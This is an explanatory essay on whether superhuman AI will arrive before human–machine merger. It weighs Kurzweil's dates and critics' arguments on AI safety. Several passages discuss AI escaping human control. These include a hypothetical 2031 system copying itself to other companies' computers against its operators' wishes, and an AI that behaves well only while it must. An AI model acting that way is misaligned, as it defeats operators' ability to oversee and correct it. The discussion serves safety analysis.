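# Will superhuman AI or human–machine merger come first? Brain uploading, neural interfaces and AI built from scratch

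## The technologies compared and what "first" means

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who works at Google, expects people to merge with artificial intelligence (AI), mainly by linking their brains to computers in the cloud. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the brain link will come in the 2030s. He argues that the link is a reason not to fear AI, because it will make AI "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor. By his dates, though, people will live with human-level AI for some years before they can merge with it.

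The number of those years, and how dangerous they would be, depends on which technology reaches what stage, and when. The terms need defining because writers use "AI", "brain simulation", "upload" and "merger" for quite different things. "First" needs defining too, because a technology can exist in a laboratory long before it matters to anyone outside.

### De novo and neuromorphic AI

De novo AI is AI that people design and train without copying any particular brain. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) uses the term for intelligence built from scratch with algorithms that programmers devise themselves. The leading example today is the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their developers choose an architecture, train it on enormous amounts of text and other data, and keep the changes that improve performance.

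Neuromorphic AI borrows principles or circuits from the brain without reproducing anyone's mind. It is easily confused with de novo AI because engineers call the structure inside today's models a "neural network", and the idea did start with neurons. The boundary is a matter of degree. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a spectrum that runs from "completely unnatural techniques" to architectures close to the brain, with the copying of an actual brain at the far end. As a rough test, a system is neuromorphic if its designers keep a component because brains have it, and de novo AI if they would replace that component with a less brain-like one that performed better.

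This boundary matters less than it might seem for deciding which comes first. Neither kind of AI is part of any person's mind, so a system of either kind that exceeded the best humans in most intellectual work would be *independent superhuman AI*, which merger is supposed to protect people from.

### Whole-brain emulation and uploading

A whole-brain emulation is a software model of a particular brain, built from a detailed scan of its structure and so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original (Sandberg, 2013, *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists three technologies that this would require: scanning, translation of the scans into a model, and hardware powerful enough to run the model.

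Sandberg points out that engineers might not need to understand how the brain produces thought in order to emulate it. This distinguishes emulation from neuromorphic AI, though people often group the two because both start from the brain. In Eth's comparison, neuromorphic AI needs more conceptual understanding, while emulation needs more knowledge of details. A neuromorphic engineer who understands a principle can ignore the rest of the tissue, but someone trying to reproduce a particular person can't, or at least can't know in advance which parts to ignore.

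"Uploading" means making such an emulation of a person. Many writers use the two words as synonyms, which does little harm. The procedure makes a copy, though "uploading" suggests that a mind moves from the skull into the machine. In the version Bostrom describes, technicians scan slices of the brain, so the original would not survive. Philosophers have long disputed whether the person survives as the copy, and an emulation that behaved exactly like the person would not settle the question.

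Some systems would resemble a brain emulation without being one. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain, not copied from any particular person, somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that a poor copy of a specific brain might be humanlike without being anyone in particular, or might do some human tasks but be alien in other respects. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom thinks a crude process that produces a "distorted human-ish mind" would probably come before a faithful one.

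A simulated fly brain is harder to classify. Such a model starts from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Structure is only part of what an emulation needs, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) treats the recording of brain activity and computational modelling as separate fields alongside connectomics. A perfect model that behaved just like the fly would be good evidence that the method works on a small brain. But no person would have been uploaded, so in the contest with superhuman AI it counts only as *partial brain emulation*, a working model of some part or mechanism that falls short of a whole person.

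A chatbot trained on one person's letters, messages and recordings goes wrong in the opposite way, since it may seem very much like the person but copies nothing from their brain. Kurzweil expects increasingly realistic simulations of this kind by the end of the decade, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report, and calls such a second version of a person "You 2". The same report raises the question of whether the copy would be the person or an imitation. In technical terms it is fairly clearly an imitation, because the chatbot is de novo AI fitted to an outward record. If asked about an afternoon the person never mentioned to anyone, it could only guess, whereas an emulation would have the memory if the scan had captured whatever in the brain stores it.

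### Neural interfaces and merger

A neural interface, or brain–computer interface, is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or both. It works alongside a functioning biological brain, unlike an emulation, which runs without one.

Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has put wireless chips into the brains of roughly a dozen people, and that patients with spinal cord injuries use them to control computers by thought. When a paralysed patient moves a cursor this way, signals run from brain to machine, and software works out from the activity of neurons where the patient wants the cursor to go. This neural interface helps the patient greatly, but it is not yet merger, because whatever the computer calculates still reaches the patient through the eyes, as it does for anyone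 using a mouse.

*Merger* means any arrangement that makes machine intelligence part of a person's own thinking, whether through a neural interface or through emulation. For Kurzweil, it means adding layers in the cloud to the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he associates with abstract thought. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) presents his view alongside that of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that after too many changes whoever remains "may not even be you". If she is right, a technically successful merger could protect someone other than the person who chose it.

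Smartphones also test the definition of merger. In a Fortune interview, *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), Kurzweil called phones "brain extenders" but granted that most such devices have no physical connection to the brain. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he described the brain link as a faster version of what people already do with their phones, without the wait while they type. In September 2026 he spoke of merging the smartphone with the brain, and Oreskovic reports that he sees external devices as a barrier that slows access to AI.

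This continuity is partly real, since people have long used outside aids to think better, and Bostrom counts notepads and spreadsheets among them. But if owning a phone were merger, most people would have merged already, and the promise of future protection would be empty. Somebody who asks a chatbot for advice on a phone is consulting an independent AI, and has to read the answer and decide whether to trust it. Kurzweil sometimes stretches the idea to cover AI's origins. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he argues that AI is "not an alien invasion" because it evolves from within humanity and will reflect it. That may be a reason for optimism, but it is a claim about where AI comes from, and a machine that people made can still act independently of all of them.

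Drawing the line at the skull is somewhat arbitrary, since a slow implant might add less to a person's thinking than a good phone does. How much protection merger offers depends on how much it adds to people's thinking and how many people have it. The narrower term *mature merger* therefore means merger that improves a person's thinking enough to matter against superhuman AI and is used widely enough to make a difference.

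### Four meanings of "arrives"

When people say a technology has arrived, they may mean that it has been demonstrated once, matches human performance, exceeds human performance, or is widely used. These milestones look different for each technology.

| Milestone | De novo AI | Neural interface | Whole-brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | One system does a task that until then took a human mind | One patient moves a cursor by thought | One scanned human brain runs as a model |
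| Human-level performance | A system can do whatever a person can do | No clear meaning, since the user is already human | The model thinks as well as its owner did |
| Superhuman performance | A system exceeds the best humans in most intellectual work | A user outthinks the best people who have no device | The model runs far faster than a brain, or somebody improves it |
| Wide use | Many people and firms rely on such systems | A large share of the public has the device | Many people have uploaded, or copies do much of the world's work |

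"Human level" is the least clearly defined of the four terms. Kurzweil told Science Friday that it means a computer that can do basically anything a human can do. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* uses a vaguer standard that includes any system not clearly below or above humans. Kurzweil's 2029 date is based on a strict form of the Turing test, in which an AI has to converse by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. Kurzweil points out that the AI would have to hide its strengths to pass, because instant answers to every mathematics problem would give it away, so it would already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. His date for human-level AI is therefore nearly a date for superhuman AI as well. Bostrom's "superintelligence" is a higher standard that requires vastly outperforming the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. A system could beat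 the best humans in most fields for years without meeting it.

With emulation, the human-level and superhuman milestones could come close together. The first faithful emulation of a human would be at human level as soon as it ran properly, because it would copy the person's skills too. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compared this to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology, where years of slightly better lock-picking yield nothing until the door opens. Running the emulation faster could then make it superhuman. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* gives a human brain running at 1,000 times its normal speed as an example of intelligence above the human level. This assumes there is hardware to spare. If the first emulation needed a whole data centre to think at a tenth of human speed, the superhuman milestone would come later.

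Judging two technologies by different rows of the table can reverse their order of arrival. For example, two observers might both accept Kurzweil's dates and agree on all the facts about brain implants and human-level AI. One counts the interface as having arrived with Neuralink's dozen or so patients, but counts human-level AI only once the public uses it, which cannot be before 2029. For this observer, the interface comes first by at least three years. The other dates AI from the first human-level laboratory system, in 2029, and the interface from mass use, in the 2030s at the earliest, so AI comes first.

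Comparing the technologies by the same measure avoids this trick, but the measure can still be the wrong one. Language models are far ahead by number of users. Kurzweil guessed in 2024 that tens of millions of people had probably tried one, compared with those dozen implants. But the number of users is a poor guide to whether a system is superhuman, and the danger is supposed to start at superhuman performance.

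For safety, the two technologies need to be compared at different stages. A single superhuman system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Eth thinks the first de novo AI at general human level might turn out vastly more capable than the smartest people and quickly take over, while one more mind of ordinary human ability would change little in a world that already had seven billion. Merger helps the people who have it, so one enhanced volunteer in a laboratory would not protect the public. *The gap* therefore runs from the first independent superhuman AI, anywhere, to mature merger, which includes wide use. This makes it longer than the gap between first demonstrations. A defender of merger could object that a small group of enhanced people might guard everyone else, in which case the gap would close sooner.

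### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI might go from human level to far beyond it. In the fast version that Bostrom describes, a "seed AI" that can modify itself designs a smarter successor, which then does the same. Each round is quicker than the last, and radical superintelligence follows within weeks or even hours. Bostrom also allows for a gradual takeoff with several competing powers. In a fast takeoff, AI would reach the human-level and superhuman milestones on almost the same date, and merger could help only if it were mature before then. A slow takeoff would leave years in which neural interfaces or emulation might catch up.

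Eth warns against confusing takeoff, a rise in intelligence, with takeover, a seizure of power. Like AI built from scratch, brain emulations could improve their own code, but he expects their takeoff to be much slower because the brain's messy architecture limits how quickly anyone could improve it.

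## Kurzweil's timeline: human-level AI first, the brain link later

Kurzweil has kept the same date for human-level AI for a quarter of a century, but he has postponed his date for the first brain links by about ten years. As a result, he now expects people to start merging with machines after AI reaches human level, whereas in 2005 he expected them to start before.

### Which dates moved and which did not

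Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2029. He repeats the prediction in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, where he mentions a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He considers the bet's rules much harder than other versions of the test.

His early dates for merger were bolder. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected nanobots, robots no bigger than a blood cell, to travel through the brain's capillaries in the 2020s and begin adding to people's thinking. They would start with "routine" functions such as sensory processing and memory, then take on pattern recognition and logical analysis. By the 2030s, the machine part of the mind would predominate. He expected merger to expand human intelligence almost beyond comprehension by about 2045, a point he called the Singularity.

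Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a "conservative projection" for successful uploading. Scanning a brain in enough detail would require nanobots, which he expected by the late 2020s, and the necessary computing would be cheap by the early 2030s. He then allowed some years for refinement. The upload would have to pass a personal Turing test, meaning that a human judge could not tell it from the person it copied. But he thought gradual uploading would matter more, in which nanobots took over more and more of a person's thinking without the person ever noticing the transfer.

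By 2013 Kurzweil had moved his date for the brain link back. He told the Fortune interviewer that the average person would have a brain connected to computers in "the 2030s", and gave 2029 for a working artificial brain. He did not mention that he had once expected the nanobots sooner. He gave the 2030s again in a 2019 talk, which Mind Matters' *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil* reports, and in the 2024 book. When someone at the talk asked how soon everything in his brain could be collected, he said that this would mean going inside the brain and would be possible in the 2030s.

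| Milestone | Date in the 2005 book | Later statements |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the Turing test | 2029 | 2029 |
| Nanobots start adding to people's thinking | 2020s | 2030s |
| Nanobots can scan a whole brain from inside | Late 2020s | 2030s |
| Singularity | About 2045 | About 2045 |

### How he derives 2029

The derivation starts with how much computing the brain does. Kurzweil put the computing needed to match a brain's abilities at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on what it takes to re-create regions of the brain at human levels of performance. He estimated that uploading a particular person would take a thousand times more, 10¹⁹, because the computer would have to represent the details of each neuron and connection.

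He then worked out when that much computing would become cheap. A personal computer in 2005 did more than 10⁹ calculations per second, and from his chart of computing power he projected 10¹⁶ by 2025. He moved the date up to about 2020, at a price of $1,000, by including two other sources of computing power. Chips built for one repetitive kind of calculation might do a thousand times more for the same money, and at least 99% of the capacity of computers on the internet was idle.

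Kurzweil reached a similar date by estimating the capacity of human memory. An expert in any field knows roughly 100,000 "chunks", such as board positions for a chess master. If professional knowledge is 1% of what a person knows, and each chunk takes a million bits to store, a human memory holds about 10¹³ bits. He expected $1,000 to buy that much storage by about 2018.

He expected the software to take about a decade longer, and he based this forecast on brain research. He said that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data on the brain were both doubling every year, and that researchers were turning the data into working models soon after they had it. In the 2020s, nanobots would supply the remaining detail by scanning the brain from inside. His 2005 argument therefore depended on having nanobots in the brain before human-level AI, because they would provide much of what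 programmers had to know.

One of Kurzweil's examples shows how much he assumed in this step. Researchers in Texas had simulated the cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement, using a little over 10,000 neurons. After some tuning, the simulation learned to link a tone with a puff of air to the eye much as people and animals do. Kurzweil thought the simulation would not be difficult to enlarge, but the real cerebellum has more than half of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons, or about five million for every neuron in the model.

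*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, also questions the software step, though it counts this among the argument's minor gaps. Kurzweil argues that software will improve fast, but he never measures its progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so it is unclear why the software would be ready on time. Other commentators disagree with him mainly about how quickly understanding of the brain is growing, and AI Impacts thinks settling this would take better measures of progress in neuroscience.

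Engineers built today's language models without nanobots or a map of a human brain, so Kurzweil's date for human-level AI no longer depends on either. He credits the recent advances to "connectionism", in which networks of simple units learn from data. Researchers largely ignored this approach until the mid-2010s, when hardware became powerful enough.

The hardware has improved more slowly than Kurzweil projected. He writes in 2024 that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, which fits his figure of one doubling every sixteen months. Getting from 10⁹ to 10¹⁶ takes about 23 doublings, or 31 years at that rate, so $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing in the mid-2030s instead of 2020. The comparison is rough, since the two books may not track quite the same machines. The slower pace barely weakens his prediction of human-level AI by 2029, because the companies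 that train large models spend vastly more than $1,000. He may well be right about that date, but largely for reasons he did not give in 2005.

### How he derives 2045

The date for the Singularity comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructs from the 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world by then spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines therefore add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
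3. All living human brains together also manage about 10²⁶, so the world adds the equivalent of humanity's brainpower every year. Kurzweil does not think this is profound enough to call a singularity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶. A year's new machines are then a billion times more powerful than all human brains today, and this he does call the Singularity.

AI Impacts sees no clear reason for choosing a billion. The number might work as an upper limit, since something disruptive should have happened by then, but the events of the early 2030s could be disruptive enough. A smaller complaint is that Kurzweil counts the computers made in a year rather than all those in use, though the totals are probably similar. Another is that he lists advantages machines have over brains, such as accuracy and the ability to run at peak capacity all the time, without showing that machines are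 better overall.

The pace is also a problem. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, and fitting them into about thirteen years would require one every five or six months. At the sixteen-month rate in Kurzweil's 2024 book, they would take forty years and end in the 2070s. He nevertheless writes in that book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

The calculation has a more basic flaw for anyone hoping that merging with machines will keep them safe. It counts total computing power, whether or not any of it is connected to a brain. If nanobots never worked, the same steps would still lead to 2045, with all of that computing power outside people's heads.

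### What the nanobot date rests on

Kurzweil's case for the brain link therefore rests mainly on miniaturisation. Engineers keep making devices smaller and cheaper, and in 2005 he concluded from this trend that medical nanobots would be feasible within about 25 years, or by about 2030. Other passages in the same book describe them working in the brain in the 2020s, which doesn't fit well with that estimate. He still relied on the trend in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), a set of short interviews, where he said that machines will end up inside the body "because miniaturization is another exponential trend".

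A small enough device could reach a neuron, but it would also have to read the neuron's activity, send back signals that the brain can use, and stay in contact with a computer outside the body. Billions of these devices would have to do this without harming surrounding tissue. Kurzweil's 2005 evidence that such devices were coming was thin. He cited a device that had cured type 1 diabetes in rats by releasing insulin through pores seven nanometres wide, and the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas's conceptual designs for robotic blood cells.

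Ted Berger's group at the University of Southern California came closer to what a brain link would need. They stimulated slices of rat hippocampus, a region vital for forming memories, millions of times to learn which input produced which output, and then programmed a chip to respond the same way. They had not yet tried the chip in a live animal. The work was promising, but one chip for one region doesn't show how fast communication with neurons is improving, so it can't support a date the way the falling price of computing can.

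In 2024 Kurzweil added another reason to expect the link, writing that people will engineer it "aided by superhuman AI". This is probably the best argument for a date in the 2030s, since such AI might solve in a few years problems that would take human engineers several decades. But the argument requires superhuman AI to exist before the merger that is supposed to make it safe, and to be safe enough already to help design devices for people's brains.

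In Kurzweil's 2005 account, uploading also depends on AI. Copying a brain would require knowing which of its details matter, down to the position of particular molecules, and he thought nobody could confirm which details do until a simulation of human intelligence had passed the Turing test. He puts human-level AI first because both the brain link and uploading require it.

### The gap his own dates imply

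If the first links arrive between 2030 and 2039, they will come one to ten years after human-level AI. Kurzweil expects the Singularity sixteen years after human-level AI. Under the dates he gave in 2005, the first enhancements were due in the 2020s, before AI reached human level.

The first links won't protect many people, however, and Kurzweil has been less consistent about when merger will be both powerful and common. In the 2013 Fortune interview, he expected that by the late 2030s everyone, except perhaps people like the Amish, would use some conservative combination of nanobots and software to improve their immune system and memory, while fewer would use bolder products. This would put wide use eight to ten years after human-level AI, but a better memory would fall far short of letting people keep up with a superhuman machine. In 2019, according to Mind Matters, he expected it to take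 another ten years after the link for people's non-biological thinking to become "much better" than their biological thinking, which points to the 2040s. In his 2024 book he is more optimistic, predicting that by the time AI becomes an extension of people, the machine part of the mind will offer thousands of times the capacity of the biological part.

These statements suggest a gap of about eight to sixteen years between superhuman AI and mature merger, though it might be shorter. Kurzweil conceded in a 2024 Guardian interview, relayed in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*, that for a few years after 2029 AI might still fall short of the best humans at a few things, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. An AI that exceeded people at nearly everything else would still be dangerous.

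AI would keep improving in the meantime. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every sixteen months, the same money would buy about 180 times as much computing after ten years and about 4,000 times as much after sixteen years.

Kurzweil's comparison with mobile phones also suggests a slow start for the link. In the Guardian interview, he answered the worry that only the rich would benefit by saying that early phones were expensive and "did a terrible job", but about three quarters of the world's people now have a mobile phone. That is a reasonable reply about fairness in the long run, but if brain links follow the same path, they will be expensive and work badly in the years just after superhuman AI arrives, when people would need them most.

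### Merging as a safety strategy

In his IEEE Spectrum interview, Kurzweil called merging with AI "our best strategy" for keeping it safe and beneficial. He reasons that if people and AI merge, they won't be two sides that can come into conflict. He told the Guardian that "it is not going to be us versus AI". According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review of his 2024 book, he writes that AIs will become part of people, "and thus it is we who will be doing those things".

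In a chapter on perils in his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that merging more closely with machines in the 2030s will increase both the promise and the danger, and that humanity may not survive if people fail to meet the challenges.

Even so, "we" will be doing those things only if the non-biological part of the combined mind shares the person's values. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that by the 2040s this part will be billions of times more capable and the biological part "of increasingly little consequence". If the non-biological part has aims of its own, attaching it to a brain won't change them, and the brain would be too weak to overrule it. Someone still has to build the non-biological part so that it does what the person wants.

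In the same set of IEEE Spectrum interviews, Bostrom said his biggest worry about human-level AI was "scalable control", meaning how to engineer AI that keeps acting as an extension of human will as it becomes more intelligent. Kurzweil uses almost the same word for what a brain link will accomplish, but Bostrom treats scalable control as an unsolved research problem, and a faster connection doesn't obviously help solve it.

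A link could also give an attacker a way in. Kurzweil raised this in 2005, in an imagined conversation with a woman named Molly, who worries about nanobots in her blood catching software viruses. He replies that firewalls work reasonably well and that people won't have much software running in their bodies and brains for another couple of decades. When she objects that virus writers will improve too, he grants that it will be "a nervous standoff". If human-level AI arrives before the brain link, as he now predicts, the people defending the first links might face attackers with superhuman AI.

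### "We are already on that path"

Kurzweil argues that merger has already begun. In 2017 he said that "we are already on that path", and that hardly anyone could do their job or get an education without AI. He also says that whether intelligent machines are inside or outside the body "is not a critical issue". If he is right on both points, merger doesn't have to wait for nanobots, because people and AI are already merging.

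The first reply is partly right. AI tools let people do things they otherwise couldn't, including some that matter for safety, such as finding software flaws before an attacker does. A society full of people with these tools would probably cope better with a dangerous AI. But the tools are still independent AI, so people have to trust them, and merger was supposed to remove the need for that trust.

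Suppose that in 2031 a superhuman system in a data centre starts copying itself to other companies' computers against its operators' wishes. Hundreds of millions of people have an AI assistant on their phones, many using it all day, but the assistants give them no say over what the system does. They may not be able to tell that anything is wrong, and if they ask their assistants, they have to rely on the answers. By the loose definition these people have merged with AI, but they have none of the protection that Kurzweil promises, because the system's actions are in no sense theirs.

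Relying on a machine can also leave people less able to check it. Kurzweil told Fortune that calculators had made long division a lost skill, but he didn't think this mattered much, since calculators weren't going away and people can save their brains for other things. He is surely right about calculators, which have no aims and give answers that are easy to verify. Someone who has stopped learning how to reason about medicine or law because an AI does it better is in a weaker position if the AI is wrong or has different aims from theirs.

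As for the second reply, Kurzweil is right that an AI's location alone makes little difference to its safety. A chip under the skull that passed on messages from an untrustworthy AI would be no safer than a phone that did the same. But this weakens the case for merger as a defence, because moving AI into the head doesn't make it safe.

Kurzweil does treat location as important when he explains why people will want the link. In 2013 he complained of how long it takes to read a book or learn a language, and said that a larger neocortex might allow a leap like the one that gave humans language and art. More recently he told Wired that today's interfaces need to be faster, which he expects by the 2030s, according to the broadcasting-industry site NAB Amplify. If phones are too slow to give people the full power of AI, a person with a phone can't keep up with AI that runs at full speed. The two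 replies work only if merger is defined too broadly to offer protection, and a definition narrow enough to offer some would still mean waiting until at least the 2030s.

For the years in between, Kurzweil seems to rely on the AI companies. In the Guardian interview he said that all the major ones were putting more effort into making their systems safe and aligned with human values than into new advances. Rich Stanton, who wrote the PC Gamer article, flatly disbelieves this because, he says, nothing in the technology industry has ever worked that way. Neither gives figures. If Kurzweil is right, though, ordinary safety work will have to control superhuman AI for years without merger, and it is hard to see why that work would need merger afterwards.

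### Subsense

In September 2026 Kurzweil joined Subsense, a four-year-old company in Palo Alto, California, as an adviser on its products and vision. Oreskovic reports that it has raised $27 million to develop a neural interface that needs no surgery. Users would inhale charged nanoparticles, as they would an allergy spray, and the particles would travel into the brain. A cap or headset with magnetic coils would then control them to stimulate neurons in chosen areas or read their activity.

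This is the closest Kurzweil has come to working on the brain link he predicts. Like his nanobots, Subsense's particles are tiny and don't require opening the skull. But they are much simpler than the nanobots, which were supposed to be computerised devices that connect the brain to the cloud by themselves. The particles do nothing useful without the cap, and the cap shown at the company's event was a non-working mock-up.

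The technology is still in pre-clinical development. Subsense is testing its separate elements and has done some experiments on mice. The company plans to start with medical uses and eventually offer a consumer product. Oreskovic judges that availability is years away, if the technology ever leaves the laboratory. His account of the event includes no new date from Kurzweil for the brain link. Even if the deadline is the end of the 2030s, Subsense or someone else has about thirteen years to move from mice to patients and then to healthy people who want to think faster.

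## Why merger may fail as a defence if AI comes first

By Kurzweil's dates, mature merger will come about eight to sixteen years after superhuman AI. It might still be worth having by then. But anyone who counts on it for protection has to answer an argument with four premises:

1. Merger protects people only if it gives them power comparable to that of independent AI.
2. They must have that power by the time independent AI could escape human control.
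3. Independent AI will reach that point first.
4. Merger does not restrain AI during the gap.

If all four are true, whatever keeps people safe during the gap is the real defence, and merger is at most a later benefit.

### Who has made the argument

An early version of this argument comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky thought that one determined group could speed up a good technology, whereas slowing a dangerous one takes a majority and stopping it tends to take everyone. He therefore asked which technologies people should want first, given what they can realistically speed up or delay. He saw some appeal in enhancing human intelligence, because smarter people would find it easier to build "Friendly AI", his name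 for AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. But he saw no guarantee that enhancement would be easier or safer than Friendly AI. He wrote that if one of the two is naturally much easier, people may be unable to reverse the "natural ordering", and he expected humanity to take the AI route.

An unsigned blog post, *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), applies similar caution to uploading. Someone nervous about AI might prefer to scan people into computers and upgrade them slowly until they are super-smart, before anyone builds an AI. The post considers whether this is possible before whether it is desirable, because people easily get attached to attractive options they don't really have. Its writer isn't confident that Friendly AI is easier or safer than enhancement, and objects only to people who assume the opposite.

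In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom covers several routes to greater-than-human intelligence. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary, he thinks the choice of route might matter a lot even if they all lead to similar capabilities. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser later cited the book against the idea that neural interfaces would make AI safe. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav points out that the chapter Muehlhauser cited is about whether interfaces could produce a superintelligence, and barely covers whether the result would share human values.

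By then two technology executives had popularised merger as a safety plan. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Like Kurzweil, he thinks it has already begun. Musk suggested the same year that people could avoid becoming irrelevant by becoming cyborgs. At a Neuralink presentation reported by Verdict, he said that a fast enough brain interface would give people "the option of merging with AI".

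Neither passage deals with the order of arrival, and Altman's post even blurs it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* quotes him as putting most Silicon Valley guesses between 2025 and 2075 for the year when people and machines will merge or, failing that, when AI or a genetically enhanced species will surpass people. Giving one range for both events hides how many years separate them, which is the question that matters for safety. The fifty-year range is at least three times as long as Kurzweil's longest gap.

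The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots* replied to Musk within days. It gives two reasons for doubt: hardware that connects to living tissue is slow to develop, and there may be less reason to keep people involved as the machines improve. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but someone who started work on one two to twenty years ahead of the car would not have finished before the car arrived, or even at around the same time.

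The analogy works well for the order of arrival but less well for its consequences. People never had to outrun cars, because they could drive them. If AI stays as controllable as a car, people won't need to match it either. The four premises matter only because AI might not stay controllable.

### The date condition

The argument comes down to a comparison of dates. Let *A* be the year in which independent AI could first escape human control, *S* the number of years for which other safeguards then hold, and *M* the year of mature merger. Merger can defend people only if

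*M* ≤ *A* + *S*.

"Other safeguards" means anything besides merger that might keep people safe, such as training that gives AI the right aims, operators who can shut it down, computer security, or a treaty that limits what companies build.

Kurzweil's dates put *M* between 2037 and 2045. If human-level AI is already dangerous, *A* is 2029, so the other safeguards must last for eight to sixteen years. If AI becomes dangerous ten years after it reaches human level, *A* moves to 2039, which greatly strengthens his case.

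| Years that other safeguards must hold | AI dangerous from 2029 | AI dangerous from 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| Mature merger in 2037 | 8 | None, with two years to spare |
| Mature merger in 2045 | 16 | 6 |

Kurzweil would have trouble claiming those ten years, though. He himself expects human-level AI to be superhuman in most fields already, and it is unclear why such a system would stay harmless for a decade. Further delays to merger could also cancel out the extra years. He has already postponed the first brain links by about ten years, and if mature merger were delayed by ten more, the figures for dangerous AI in 2039 would return to eight and sixteen.

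Nobody can know *S* in advance, so it is more realistic to give the safeguards some chance of failing each year. If that chance were 5%, they would have a 66% chance of lasting eight years and a 44% chance of lasting sixteen. At 1% a year, the figures would be 92% and 85%. These rates are only illustrations, and a constant rate is probably too optimistic, since the AI would keep getting more capable while the people guarding it stayed much the same.

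If nothing can stop researchers from building one AI after another, Yudkowsky says, the process is like dealing cards from a deck where the ace of clubs eventually turns up. The longer the gap between the arrival of AI and merger, the more AIs researchers would build, and the more likely it is that one would be dangerous.

### Power and shared interests

niplav doubts that merger would let people keep up with AI, which is its appeal as a defence. niplav argues that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction between a person and a computer, which multiplies what the person can do by some fixed amount. If an interface makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage is gone once the AI is twice as capable.

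Kurzweil's own figure for the rate of progress gives a rough idea of how long such an advantage would last. If AI capability doubles every sixteen months, in step with the computing power a dollar buys, a twofold advantage would last sixteen months and a thousandfold advantage a little over thirteen years. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who can download experiences and control ten computers by thought, facing an AI that does the same ten thousand times faster and controls a million computers.

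A defender of merger could fairly object that the machine part of a merged mind would run on the same chips as independent AI and improve just as fast. But the brain would not improve with it. As long as the AI is worse than people at most of a task, the AI limits what the pair can do. Once the AI is better, the person becomes the limit, and a competitor without a person in the system has the advantage. The merged mind could keep up by leaving nearly all of the thinking to its machine part, but then the person's safety would depend on that part's goals.

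The Conversation gives the hypothetical example of an airport guard whose implant scans thousands of faces a day and alerts him to possible threats. Image-recognition software of the time could mistake a person for a bicycle after a change of less than 1% in the picture. Someone who knew how to exploit this flaw could get past the guard, even though he might have spotted them with his own eyes. The implant gives him the software's speed but also its errors, and he can't check its results as fast as it produces them.

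People can also be safe among more powerful beings if those beings want the same things they do. A small child can't match the adults in the house but is usually safe with them. Altman's case for merger is really an argument for this kind of safety. He thinks that two species competing for dominance will come into conflict, and he wants "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being. If that is possible, the first premise is false, because people don't need to equal AI, only to be on good terms with it.

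Two people IEEE Spectrum interviewed in 2017 described how humans might fare well alongside advanced AI without merging with it. The economist Robin Hanson expects machines as capable as brains to displace people from almost all jobs. But he expects people to own most of the capital, which would grow as fast as the economy, so they would retire rich. Martine Rothblatt, founder of a transhumanist movement, is confident that computers will be "overwhelmingly friendly", because she sees no more of a market for a bad robot than for a bad car. If somebody builds a hostile machine at home, she expects a friendly one to catch it.

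Hanson's retirees would be safe as long as the machines, and whoever directs them, respected property law. Rothblatt's market would remove faults that customers can see, as it does with cars, but an AI that behaved well only while it had to would sell just as well as one that was truly friendly. Either Hanson or Rothblatt could still be right, but neither argument depends on brain implants. If the machines respect people's interests, people are safe without merging, so these are arguments for trusting independent AI.

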